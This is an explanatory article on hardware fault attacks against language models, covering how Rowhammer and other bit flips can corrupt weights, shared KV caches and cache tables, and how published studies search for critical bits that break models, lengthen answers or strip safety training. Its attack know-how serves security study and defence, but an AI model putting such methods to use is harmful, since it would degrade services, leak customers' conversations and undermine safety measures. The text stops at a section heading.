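# Where the hardware that runs and trains language models is exposed to fault attacks

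## What is a hardware fault, and where does a language model sit in the machine?

A hardware fault is a physical flaw or disturbance that makes a computer store, move or compute a wrong value. In the simplest case, one bit flips, so a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Most faults are accidents, but a fault attack causes one on purpose. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, traces the research to a 1975 paper on cosmic rays that upset circuits in satellites. It dates the idea of an attack to 1997, when a theoretical model showed how hardware faults could break encryption. Neural networks later became a target, followed by large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

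A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes of memory, and the machine reads them repeatedly while it answers. Someone who changes a few of them in a running server changes the model without editing its file or sending it an unusual prompt.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard vocabulary for faults and their consequences. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the wrong part of the system's state, and a failure is a wrong result that reaches the user. If a particle strike alters one of a model's weights and the model then gives a wrong answer, the strike is the fault, the altered weight is the error, and the wrong answer is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites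 the wrong value or never uses it.

Hardware makers classify faults by their outcome. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. A fault is benign if the output stays correct, and corrected if a protection circuit repairs the value. If the hardware detects the damage but cannot repair it, the error is called uncorrectable, and the program normally stops. The remaining case is silent data corruption, in which the program finishes with the wrong output and no hardware check reports an error. Liu and colleagues mention an election in which a cosmic ray added 4,096 votes to the count, an amount that one flipped bit can add because it is two to the twelfth power.

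### Accidents and attacks

Some accidental faults leave the hardware undamaged. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching processor errors, lists causes such as neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from a chip's own packaging, which briefly release stray charge in a circuit. Other accidental faults are permanent and come from manufacturing defects, design bugs, and transistors that wear out with use. Manufacturers test for defects, but some faulty chips pass, and some of those start to miscalculate only after weeks or months in service.

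Permanent flaws now seem to matter more than radiation. Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for bit flips caused by radiation, and attributes this to the density of modern accelerator chips. Wear is also a large factor, at least at ByteDance. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 of the company's GPUs that had silently corrupted data. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the company's confirmed cases, and 40 percent surfaced around a year into service. The faults were in the computing logic, not the memory, which had error correction.

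This is still very rare for any single GPU. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for more than two centuries per incident, while a cluster of 16,000 would have one about every five days.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults caused by attackers in the same scheme as those caused by cosmic rays. Their malicious faults include power fluctuations, radiation and heat, such as heating memory chips with a hairdryer to get past a software protection. The physics can be the same in both cases, but natural radiation hits bits at random, while an attacker tries to choose which value changes and can try again. Engineers design most protections for rare, scattered errors, which gives an attacker reason to cause frequent or clustered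 ones.

Even accidental faults often do more than flip a single bit. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-centre GPU running small arithmetic programs rather than a language model. About half of the corrupted values came out as zero. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40 percent had only one flipped bit.

### How memory holds a bit

Main memory and GPU memory are both DRAM. A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which holds one bit as electric charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to a wire that the whole column shares. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. To read data, the memory controller has to open a full row. All the row's transistors switch on together, the charges flow onto the column wires, and a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer senses them. Reading partly drains the cell, as *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications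 with Agents* (2026) notes, so the amplifiers have to restore the value at once. Each bank can have only one row open at a time.

Charge also leaks when nothing reads the cell, so the controller refreshes every row on a schedule, restoring the charge before too much is gone. *ColumnKeeper* (2026), a paper on disturbance errors in DRAM, gives the usual interval as 64 milliseconds for DDR4 and 32 milliseconds for DDR5, the newer of the two current generations of server memory.

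Refresh restores whatever value the amplifiers sense. If a cell has lost so much charge that its 1 reads as a 0, the next refresh writes a 0, and later refreshes preserve the error. Rowhammer, the best-known way to flip bits from software, makes cells leak too much charge between refreshes.

GPU memory follows the same cycle. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes a ring of memory chips around the GPU on the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, with 16 banks in each chip. These chips are GDDR, a flat type of memory, whereas most data-centre accelerators use HBM, which stacks the memory dies in layers.

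Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits with each block of data, which the controller uses to check the block when reading it. The common form, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three or more can go undetected.

### One weight's way through a server

A single weight starts as two bytes in a model file on a drive. If its value there is wrong, every server that loads the file will load the wrong value until somebody replaces the file. A change is also easiest to notice in the file, because its contents should stay the same.

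When the service starts, the operating system reads the file into main memory. It often keeps that copy in the page cache until it needs the space or the machine restarts, so that the next start is faster. If a bit flips in the cached copy, the file on the drive and the model already running on the GPU are still correct, but the next start may load the wrong weight. If the model runs on the server's main processor instead, the weights stay in main memory (DRAM), and every request reads them from there.

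Otherwise the weight crosses to the GPU over PCI Express, the standard link between a processor and its add-in cards. The weight is in transit for a tiny fraction of a second, but an error introduced then can last for weeks because the GPU stores what arrives.

The weight stays in GPU memory while the service runs. The service reads weights to answer requests but never writes them, so a wrong weight affects every later request that uses it until the operator reloads the model from a clean copy.

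The GPU chip does the arithmetic. It contains many processing blocks, each with a small cache, and a larger cache that they share. The weight passes through both caches into a block's registers, then into a tensor core, a circuit for multiplying matrices. The caches hold only megabytes of the model's gigabytes, so the chip has to fetch most weights again for every word or word fragment (token) of the answer. A bit flip in a cached copy disappears when the chip discards that copy.

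The tensor core multiplies each weight by an activation, an intermediate number computed for the current request. A wrong product affects one computation, and the next starts again from the stored weights. The same is true of errors on the links between GPUs. Operators split large models across several GPUs, which keep their weights in place and exchange mainly activations while answering a request.

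A wrong activation can affect more than one computation, because a language model reads its own output. If the error changes a token, every later token of that answer builds on the mistake. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared simulated faults in activations and weights, using software to flip bits in three language models of roughly four to nine billion weights. On a programming test, the models averaged 42.4 percent without faults, 40.2 percent with one bit flipped in an activation while the model was reading the prompt, and 38.2 percent with one bit flipped in a weight.

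On multiple-choice questions, where the first token of the answer decides the result, the order could reverse, with a flipped activation doing more harm than a flipped weight. On a science test, a flip while the model was generating that token lowered the score by about three points if it hit an activation and half a point if it hit a weight. A wrong value that lasts longer has more chances to do harm, but it doesn't necessarily do more harm each time. Each of these trials covered only one prompt, and on a server the altered weight would still be there for the next customer.

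Faults from defective circuits don't fit any of these lifetimes. Each wrong product disappears immediately, but the circuit can make another. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed their faulty GPUs, some devices repeated the error every time, while others repeated it about once in a hundred million replays.

### What else sits beside the weights

The largest neighbour is often the cache of past tokens, or KV cache. It stores what the model has computed about the conversation so far, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Its entries stay in memory longer than ordinary activations. *SHIELD* (2026), a memory design for language models on small chips outside the data centre, includes a simulation of how this affects error tolerance. Short-lived activations tolerated an error rate of 25 percent in their least significant bits.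 The same bits in the cache tolerated only about 0.01 percent before long texts got noticeably worse.

Serving software can make a fault in the cache last longer by sharing the cache between requests. If many requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, computes that part once and reuses the copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip single bits in such a copy, testing two models with eight billion weights each. The share of altered answers did not decline over the next 100 requests, and the damaged block was still in the cache at the end of all 240 runs. In a separate test, requests with a different opening gave exactly the same answers as before. A flip in a shared copy therefore lasts almost as long as a flip in a weight, but it affects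 only requests that begin with the shared text.

Memory also holds program code, both the server's own and the routines that run on the GPU. A bit flip in this code changes an instruction, which can crash the program or make it skip a step. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. One wrong bit in a page table can point a program at memory that belongs to someone else, and the program may then be able to read or change that person's data.

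Training adds gradients, which tell the program how to adjust each weight, and the optimizer's state, a set of running averages carried from step to step. It also rewrites the weights at every step, whereas inference only reads them. A wrong gradient lasts for one step, but it alters the weights and so affects every later step. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of defective GPUs in training, warns that such disturbances can build up over a long run. Reloading a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during the run, may not remove the damage, because the checkpoint may contain it too.

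### Who can reach which part

What an attacker can do to any of these parts depends mainly on access, and three kinds cover nearly all of the published work.

Ordinary code on the same machine means a program with no special rights. The attacker who could realistically run such code is a co-tenant, another cloud customer whose programs share the server or the GPU. Yamamoto and Matsuura assume this kind of attacker, though they did not carry out a physical attack. How common such co-tenants are is open to dispute. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported their finding in April 2026 to vLLM's maintainers, who declined the proposed patch because they did not consider the scenario plausible in current deployments. If a provider gives each model whole machines, there are no co-tenants who could attack it.

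Privileged software is the operating system, the hypervisor that divides a server among customers, or the driver that controls the GPU. An attacker could gain this level of control through a compromised administrator account or a malicious driver. On some processors, privileged software can set the supply voltage or the clock speed, and a bad setting causes miscalculation. Liu and colleagues are therefore too narrow in calling Rowhammer the only fault attack that works purely through software. An administrator can usually overwrite the weights without a fault attack, so these attacks matter mainly in confidential computing, where the hardware encrypts a customer's data in use to keep the machine's operator out.

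People with physical access include the owner of a phone or other device with a model inside, a technician in a data centre, and a supplier who handles the parts before delivery. They can cause a glitch, which is a brief disturbance of the voltage or clock from outside. They can also use electromagnetic pulses or lasers, or place small boards (interposers) between a component and its socket. Liu and colleagues estimate that equipment costs range from about 50 dollars for a simple glitch to more than 50,000 dollars for a good laser setup.

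For each component, the table gives the least access that could in principle be enough for a fault attack. An entry does not mean that anyone has carried out the attack.

| Component | What it holds or carries | Least access a fault attack would need |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drive | Model file, checkpoints | Privileged software or physical access |
| Server main memory | Cached model file, page tables, weights of models that run on the main processor | Ordinary code on the same machine |
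| Link from processor to GPU | Weights during loading, then requests and answers | Physical access |
| GPU memory | Weights, cache of past tokens, GPU code and page tables; gradients and optimizer state in training | Ordinary code on the same GPU |
| Caches and arithmetic units | Working copies of weights, activations | Privileged software where it controls voltage or clock, otherwise physical access |
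| Links between GPUs and servers | Activations; gradients in training | Privileged software on the network equipment, or physical access |
| Phone or edge device | The whole model | Ordinary code (an app) for its memory, privileged software or physical access for its processor |

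## How much damage can a few flipped bits do?

The harm from a flipped bit depends first on the bit's place in the number. A weight of 0.5 shows this in BF16, FP16 and INT8, three formats that language models commonly use. BF16 and FP16 are floating-point formats that divide 16 bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the number's size, and a fraction that supplies its digits. The exponent has eight bits in BF16 and five in FP16. INT8 is a quantized format, which saves space by rounding. It stores a whole number from −128 to 127 in eight bits, and the program multiplies that number by a fixed step to get the weight back. If the step is 0.01, INT8 stores 0.5 as 50.

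The top exponent bit of 0.5 is 0 in both BF16 and FP16. Flipping it multiplies the value by 2^128 in BF16 and by 2^16 in FP16. The top bit of an INT8 number counts for −128, so flipping it turns 50 into −78.

| Format | Bits that store 0.5 | Value after the top exponent bit flips (INT8: the top bit) | Value after the lowest bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0 01111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.5039 |
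| FP16 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| INT8, step 0.01 | 00110010 | −0.78 | 0.51 |

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) points out that a huge weight value can work against an attacker. The value stands out when compared with other weights in the layer, and it can make later calculations overflow and crash the program.

Most flips have a much smaller effect. If 0.5 is stored in BF16, flipping any one of 15 of its 16 bits gives a value between −0.5 and 1. In INT8, a single flip changes a weight by at most 128 steps, which is 1.28 in this example.

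A changed weight does much harm only if the activation it multiplies is also large, because the error in the product is the change in the weight times the activation. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the activations in one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model. One input channel reached a value of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The INT8 flip in the table changes the weight by 1.28, which would shift the product by about 7.7 in the outlier channel and by no more than about 0.26 in an ordinary one.

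Liu and Chen also used software to flip bits at random in an INT8 version of the same model. They flipped three bits in every 10,000, or well over 100,000 at once. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and counted anything above 100 as a failure. Only 26 of 500 trials failed, although the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442. When they examined some of the failures, they found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. In the cases they traced, those bits belonged to weights that multiply the same outlier channel.

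Random flips are mostly harmless, even in large numbers, because so few bits matter this much. An attacker with a copy of the model can look for those bits in advance.

### How attackers find the bits that matter

Researchers first developed this kind of search on image classifiers. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan showed that a few chosen flips could reduce a classifier to guessing. A year later, they used flips to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared. Language models have hundreds of times as many weights, and many researchers expected the redundancy to protect them.

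In early experiments, the position of the flipped bits evidently mattered more than their number. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Almalky, Zhou and colleagues in which Qwen-1.8B still had 94 percent accuracy on a sentiment test after 500 sign bits were flipped. But GenBFA, a 2024 method, made INT8 models fail with three to ten flips.

Most searches follow the same outline. The attacker works on a private copy of the model and uses the gradient, which developers also use in training, to estimate how strongly the model's error reacts to a small change in each weight. The attacker multiplies this estimate by how far a flip could move the weight, then tries the highest-scoring flips one at a time in software. Guo and colleagues needed about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU to search a model with 14 billion weights.

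### Breaking a model with one flip

Guo and colleagues ran their search on seven main models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They accepted only flips that kept the weight within the range of values already present in its layer. In BF16, the models scored 53 to 77 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. After one simulated flip, they all scored zero. Guessing would earn 25 percent, so a zero suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers.

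Flips found using MMLU also lowered scores on other tests. Qwen3-8B fell from 62 percent to zero on school mathematics problems and from 83 to 41 percent on easy science questions. The headline figures somewhat overstate the damage, since each is the best of three runs on 100 questions, apparently the same questions used to choose which flip to keep. But the results on other tests make it unlikely that selection alone explains the effect.

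Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, went further and tried to choose the kind of failure. They worked with GGUF files, a format that packs a quantized model into a single file, and ranked bits for three outcomes: factual errors, weak reasoning and harmful content, which they call "Artificial Bad Intelligence". Flipping bits from this last group cut average accuracy to 5.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for randomly chosen bits, and 91.2 percent of the sampled answers got past the model's safety training. Flips in the file's header or metadata stopped the model from working, which an operator would notice at once.

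The paper also claims to have flipped a bit in the memory of a real machine over a network. It reports that this took about 32 seconds and cut the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 73.5 percent to zero.

There are good reasons to doubt the hardware claim. The paper reports an attack rate of about 464 memory accesses per second. Memory is refreshed every 64 milliseconds, so that allows roughly 30 accesses between refreshes, whereas Rowhammer attacks normally need thousands. The paper also doesn't identify the memory module, and one of its tables lists more than 60,000 flips for an attack on a single bit. Until somebody reproduces the result, the paper is better evidence of how a flip affects a model than of how to cause one.

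### Making answers longer

An attacker may prefer a model that keeps working but costs more to run. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for bit flips that make this token less likely, changing only the weights that score it. The relative odds of all other tokens stay the same, so the text can remain fluent while it gets longer.

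In tests on ten INT8 models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, one to four simulated bit flips made at least 90 percent of each model's answers run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. Before the flips, nine of the models gave answers that averaged 200 to 400 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, a single flip pushed all 100 test answers to the limit.

Restricting the flips to one small group of weights was important, because when Yan, Li and colleagues flipped bits anywhere in the model, the calculation often broke down after a few flips or the text filled with garbled symbols. They suspect that language models are more prone to this than image classifiers because each step of an answer builds on the previous one.

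An attacker can also get very long answers by writing a special prompt, but then the attacker has to pay for the tokens. A changed weight lengthens other people's answers, so customers who pay by the token get larger bills and the provider's machines have less time for other requests. A cap on answer length limits the cost of each request but doesn't repair the model.

In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pursued the same goal in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The team found that some experts are active mainly when the model is about to end its answer, and flipped bits in the router so that it would choose those experts less often.

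The attack flipped three bits per expert in 2 to 40 experts, for a total of roughly 6 to 120 flips, many more than in BitHydra. The "infinite" loops in the paper's subtitle are answers that run until they reach a limit, 1,024 tokens in the main experiments.

The clearest success was on Mixtral, a model with 47 billion weights. Flips aimed at 37 experts made its answers on a news-classification test about 26 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 84 to 80 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was harder to affect. Flips aimed at 25 experts made its answers roughly three to seven times as long, but flips aimed at four experts lengthened them by no more than 37 percent.

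The largest increase in answer length was on a sentiment test, where DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers grew more than 800-fold. A normal answer there is only about one token long, and accuracy fell from 92 to 2 percent, which makes this result the least useful to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. The average increase of 5,912 percent in the paper's abstract comes from switching experts off directly in software, without flipping any bits. Lin and colleagues say they did not carry out the attack on hardware.

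### What the attacker must know

All four attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a company that trains its own model, or retrains an open one on private data, may keep its weights secret.

Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Invisible Hands* that their attack needs no gradients, no data and no weights from the victim. The attacker knows only the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. The attacker runs public text through a public model with the same architecture and looks for large weights that are multiplied by large activations, much like the outliers in Liu and Chen's experiment. Skipping the gradients also halves the memory the search needs, to about 34 gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights.

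In a version of Llama-2-7B with four-bit weights (INT4), the method found a single bit whose simulated flip reduced the MMLU score from 39.5 to 23.5 percent, which is no better than guessing. A similar drop in Mistral-7B took 24 flips. With eight-bit weights (INT8), 16 or fewer flips ruined text generation in every model tested.

The "no weights" attack still requires the weights of the public stand-in. The experiments show that bits chosen with one set of test questions also do harm on others, but they did not vary the victim's weights, so they do not show how well the same positions work on a privately retrained model.

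*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, by Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence on that point. Developers often build a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, around a public language model, and further training may then change the language model's weights. Wang and colleagues ranked bits in three language models and flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models built on them. In the Llama-2 family, one ranking method found 64 bits that each cut accuracy by at least half in all three vision-language models. In the Gemma-2 family, most of the rankings found no bit with an effect that large.

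In a related test in *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues briefly retrained three models to disturb the critical bits they had found, and the attack still made 81 to 94 percent of answers run to the length limit. Private fine-tuning of an open model is therefore weak protection. If the model's architecture were also secret, the attacker would have no stand-in to search and would be left with random flips. None of these studies includes an attack on such a model.

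| Study | Models | Format | Flips | How the bits changed | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Seven main models, 1.7–14 billion weights | BF16, INT8 | One in most cases | Simulated | Weights and sample questions |
| Yan, Lu and colleagues | Qwen and DeepSeek models | Quantized GGUF files | One | Simulated, with an unconfirmed hardware flip | The model file |
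| Yan, Li and colleagues | Ten models, 1.5–16 billion weights | INT8 | 1–4 | Simulated | Weights |
| Lin and colleagues | Four mixture-of-experts models, 16–47 billion weights | Not given in the main text | Three per expert | Simulated | Weights |
| Almalky and colleagues | Six models, 7–13 billion weights | INT8, INT4 | 1–24 | Simulated | Architecture and a public model that shares it |

### Is one flip really enough?

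In a simulation, flipping a single bit could make most of the tested models perform worse than guessing. In BF16, Guo and colleagues found between 7 and 62 such bits per model and test. They tried only the 100 top-ranked candidates each time, so the true number may be higher.

Critical bits are extremely rare. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128 billion bits in BF16, and the search found 52 that were critical on MMLU, or about one in 2.5 billion. An attacker flipping bits at random would be very unlikely to hit one in a reasonable number of tries.

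Even a good ranking includes many bits that do little damage when flipped alone. For each of three INT8 models, Wang and colleagues took the 64 top-ranked bits from each of five methods and flipped them one at a time in software. For 747 of the 960 selections, the model lost less than a tenth of its MMLU accuracy. The method from *Invisible Hands* did poorly in this test, with 59 of its 64 selections for Llama-2-7B causing losses below that threshold.

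The differences between models were just as large. Perplexity rose above 1,000 for 69 of the 320 selections in Llama-2-7B and 58 in Mistral-7B, but for only three in Gemma-2-2B. AttentionBreaker alone accounted for 61 of the 69 and 48 of the 58. The comparison puts the rankings at a slight disadvantage, because they were designed to pick bits that do damage together. It also leaves out the method of Guo and colleagues. An attacker can test the candidate bits beforehand and discard the ineffective ones, so a list with one effective bit may be enough.

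Some of the damage can also be hard to see from accuracy alone. At least 14 of the flips in Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth but made it give the same answer to more than half of the questions. Other flips made a model repeatedly return a line break or a blank, which would be easy to spot.

Larger models may better withstand many scattered flips, but they don't seem to be safe from single ones. Yan, Lu and colleagues report that 5,000 flips cut the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights to 4.8 percent, while one with 70 billion kept 58.4 percent. But for MMLU, Guo and colleagues found 40 critical bits, each able to do serious harm alone, in Qwen3-14B and only 15 in the smaller Qwen3-4B, both in BF16.

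It is harder to say whether an attacker can flip one of those bits in a real machine. Liu and Chen note that Rowhammer flips are sparse and tied to particular memory cells. A critical bit has to sit in one of those cells, and the cell has to flip in the right direction.

If a fraction p of the cells meets these conditions and the model has n critical bits in random places, the chance that at least one of them is in such a cell is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is roughly np when np is small. As an illustration, if one cell in 10,000 qualifies, the chance is about 0.5 percent with 52 critical bits and 0.02 percent with two. An attacker who can influence where the model sits in memory can try more than once, so the attacker's real odds could be much better, but none of the weight studies measures them.

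The number of bits that would work therefore matters more than whether one flip is enough. A method that finds dozens of bits, any one of which would work, gives an attacker a better chance than a method that finds a single perfect bit. An attack that needs 24 particular flips is far harder than either.

### Quantized and floating-point models

Quantization leaves an attacker fewer critical bits to choose from. Guo and colleagues found 52 critical bits for MMLU in the BF16 version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only two among the INT8 weights of the quantized version. In 3 of 14 combinations of model and test, no single INT8 bit was critical.

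A quantized model usually keeps some of its parameters in floating point, though, because they take up little space. Gemma 3 12B had no critical INT8 bits on MMLU, but the count rose to 22 when the search included the floating-point parameters. The scale factors that turn stored integers back into weights are also vulnerable. Liu and Chen mention that one wrong scale factor can distort a whole group of weights.

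Bit flips in floating-point values can cause larger changes but give the attacker less control. When Guo and colleagues removed their limit on the size of the changed value, an older search method crashed Qwen-1.8B after four flips, with sentiment accuracy still at 73 percent. With the limit in place, the same method reduced accuracy to 1 percent in 13 flips. A crash takes the service offline but also alerts the operator. INT8 models rarely crash this way because their values can't become enormous.

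### Weights and the cache of past tokens

The cache of past tokens is a smaller and less permanent target than the weights. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that flips one bit in the cache while the model is reading a prompt, and reports physically flipping the chosen bit in a run of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. This result supports a stronger claim about hardware than the simulated attacks on weights do, although it covers only one model and one test. The method also produces several candidate bits, so an attacker can try another if one cannot be flipped.

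Timing is the main difficulty in attacking the cache. An attacker can flip a bit in a weight at any moment while the service runs, but can flip a bit in one request's cache only during that request. Yamamoto and Matsuura point out that *CacheTrap* covers only this short-lived cache, and only tasks where the model picks a label. In their own tests on shared cache blocks, the altered answers were still coherent text.

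Serving software keeps a table that records which cache blocks belong to which request. In *BlockJack* (2026), the fault changes an entry for the attacker's own request so that the request reads another customer's cached conversation. This leaks private text rather than damaging the model, and the attacker doesn't have to find one sensitive bit among billions of weights or cached values.

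## How can a program flip bits in a server's main memory without write permission?

When a program tries to write to memory, the processor checks the page table and blocks the write if the address is read-only or the program has no access to it. Rowhammer gets around this check because it never writes to the data it changes. The attacker's program is allowed to read its own memory, and it does so often enough that electrical interference makes cells in a neighbouring row lose their charge.

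### How reading one row changes another

*ρHammer* (2025) explains that each time the memory controller opens a row, nearby rows lose a tiny amount of charge. Researchers use "aggressor" for the row that the program keeps opening and "victim" for the row that loses charge. Opening a row once does no harm, because the next refresh restores the lost charge.

A simplified calculation shows when refresh comes too late. Suppose a cell can lose an amount of charge m before the amplifiers misread it. Between two refreshes, it loses λ through ordinary leakage, plus δ each time a neighbouring row is activated. After N activations, the cell flips if λ + Nδ > m, so the activation threshold is (m − λ)/δ. Every refresh resets the count to zero.

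A memory bank can open a row roughly every 50 nanoseconds, so more than a million activations fit in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes in DDR4. DDR5 refreshes twice as often, which halves that number. As few as several thousand activations of a row between refreshes can flip bits in neighboring rows. Ordinary programs rarely come close to that many because the processor keeps recently used data in its caches, so repeated reads of the same data don't reach the memory chips. An attack has to make its reads bypass those caches.

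Both m and δ vary from cell to cell because of small differences in manufacturing, so some cells flip easily and most never do. The weak cells also tend to flip again when someone repeats the attack.

### How memory chips track busy rows

Researchers discovered Rowhammer on DDR3 memory, where an attacker could flip bits in a row by repeatedly opening one or both adjacent rows. *Thunderhammer* (2025) notes that this simple approach fails on DDR4 because of target row refresh (TRR). TRR looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early.

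According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, the main weakness of TRR is that it has counters for only a small number of rows. An attack called TRRespass got past it by hammering several separate rows at once. Later attacks, including Half-Double and Blacksmith, used more efficient patterns. Manufacturers keep their TRR designs secret, and the designs vary between chip models, so an attacker first has to work out how a particular chip behaves. This takes more effort, but the findings may then apply to every machine with the same chips.

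Whether bits flip depends on how long a row stays open as well as how many times it is activated. In a related attack called RowPress, the attacker keeps a row open for longer instead of opening it more often. Each activation then causes more disturbance, so bits can flip after fewer activations.

### Why model weights are a convenient target

A flipped bit in a model's weights can last as long as the service runs, because the program doesn't overwrite the weights as it does much of its other data. The weights also give an attacker many places to look for a bit that is both damaging and possible to flip. Operating systems manage memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and a model with eight billion one-byte weights fills about two million of them.

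If two processes open the same model file, the operating system may also give them the same physical copy of the weights from its page cache. Both processes have permission only to read that copy, but if an attacker running one process flips a bit in it, the other process reads the wrong weight too.

The file on disk stays correct because the operating system saves a cached page to disk only if a program has written to it, and Rowhammer flips bits without writing to the page. Yan and colleagues note in *BitHydra* that later loads use the cached copy, so restarting the model may not repair it. The machine has to discard the cached copy and read the file again.

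This kind of sharing normally happens only within a single operating system. Two containers on one server can share a cached file if both have access to it, but virtual machines each run their own operating system with its own page cache. Some hypervisors merge identical pages from different virtual machines to save space, which would recreate the problem, but operators can turn that feature off.

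### Which language models use main memory?

Models that run on the main processor are the most exposed, because they read their weights from main memory for every token. Many people run smaller models this way on desktops or on servers without a GPU. llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running them, normally maps the model file into memory, so it computes with the copy of the weights in the page cache. A flipped bit takes effect the next time the model uses that weight, and it can remain in memory after the program exits.

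Models that are too large for their GPU are exposed in a similar way. The software keeps some of the weights in main memory, and either the CPU computes those layers or the software copies the weights to the GPU each time they are needed. Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because they use only a few experts for each token. In both cases, the model relies on the weights stored in main memory, so an error there can affect every request.

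A model that fits on its GPUs uses main memory mainly while it loads, so a bit flipped there later can affect only the next start or another copy of the model started on the same machine. Some serving software also moves an idle model's weights to main memory and returns them to the GPUs when requests arrive. Large commercial services usually have enough GPU memory to hold their models, so attacks on main memory are a bigger concern for small deployments than for the best-known chatbots.

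### What an attacker needs

The attacker usually has to run a program on the same machine as the model but doesn't need administrator rights. An attacker can also flip bits over a network, but only on machines with particular hardware and software. *Thunderhammer*, a paper about flipping bits from devices plugged into a computer, lists earlier attacks that used network cards. One of them, Throwhammer, used cards that let another computer read memory directly, and it got past the isolation that an IOMMU should provide. Another, Nethammer, works only if the network software keeps bypassing or emptying the processor's cache.

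The memory must also have weak cells that flip in the right direction and sit at the same position within their page as a bit whose flip would damage the model. The pattern of weak cells differs even between modules from the same manufacturer, so an attacker can't learn it from another machine and has to test the memory on the actual server. That takes time, and a cloud customer may not know which server runs the model.

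Finally, the model's data has to be stored in those weak cells. The operating system decides where in physical memory to put each page, and an ordinary program can only influence that choice indirectly. An attacker also has to avoid flipping the wrong bits, which could crash the machine or draw attention to the attack.

### DeepHammer and the first attacks on neural networks

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) showed that all these conditions could hold at once, in the first Rowhammer attack on quantized neural networks on real hardware. The attacked models were image classifiers and speech-command recognizers, not language models. They had 270,000 to 138 million weights and ran on the main processor of a desktop computer with DDR3 memory.

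Earlier searches for damaging bits assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. Yao and colleagues' main advance was to combine the search with a map of the machine's weak memory cells. They skipped any bit they could not flip in that memory and moved on to the next most damaging one, until the model did no better than guessing.

| Model and task | Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fewest flips |
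|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, 1,000 kinds of image | 2.1 million | 72.0% | 0.19% | 2 |
| VGG-11, spoken commands | 132 million | 96.4% | 3.4% | 5 |
| VGG-16, 10 kinds of image | 138 million | 93.2% | 10.8% | 13 |
| ResNet-20, 10 kinds of image | 270,000 | 90.7% | 10.9% | 21 |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 kinds of image | 23 million | 75.6% | 0.17% | 23 |

In three runs against VGG-16, the final stage of flipping the chosen 13 to 20 bits took 66 to 96 seconds, and the attack succeeded within ten minutes on every model tested. Mapping the weak cells beforehand took about five hours per bank, so a full map of a 16-bank module would take more than three days. The attacking program also had to hold about 12 percent of the machine's memory briefly, which an operator might notice.

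The memory in these tests was unusually weak, with about 600,000 bits that could flip. To see how the attack would do on better modules, Yao and colleagues repeated it using only a random subset of the weak cells they had mapped. With one in a thousand of those cells, the attack still reduced two of four image models to guessing. It failed on the other two, including ResNet-20, which fills only about 66 pages of memory at one byte per weight and so offers few bits to choose from.

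The size of a language model should help an attacker. A 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bits, and each can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which makes 65,536 possible flips. If the memory has 600 evenly scattered weak cells, they would cover just under 1 percent of these. If the attacker can also put any page of the model on any of those cells, the chance of being able to flip at least one critical bit is about 2 percent when the model has two such bits, and about 38 percent when it has 52, the number that the search in *SBFA* found for Llama 3.1 8B in BF16. Real placement is less flexible, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

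### TFL and the evidence for language models

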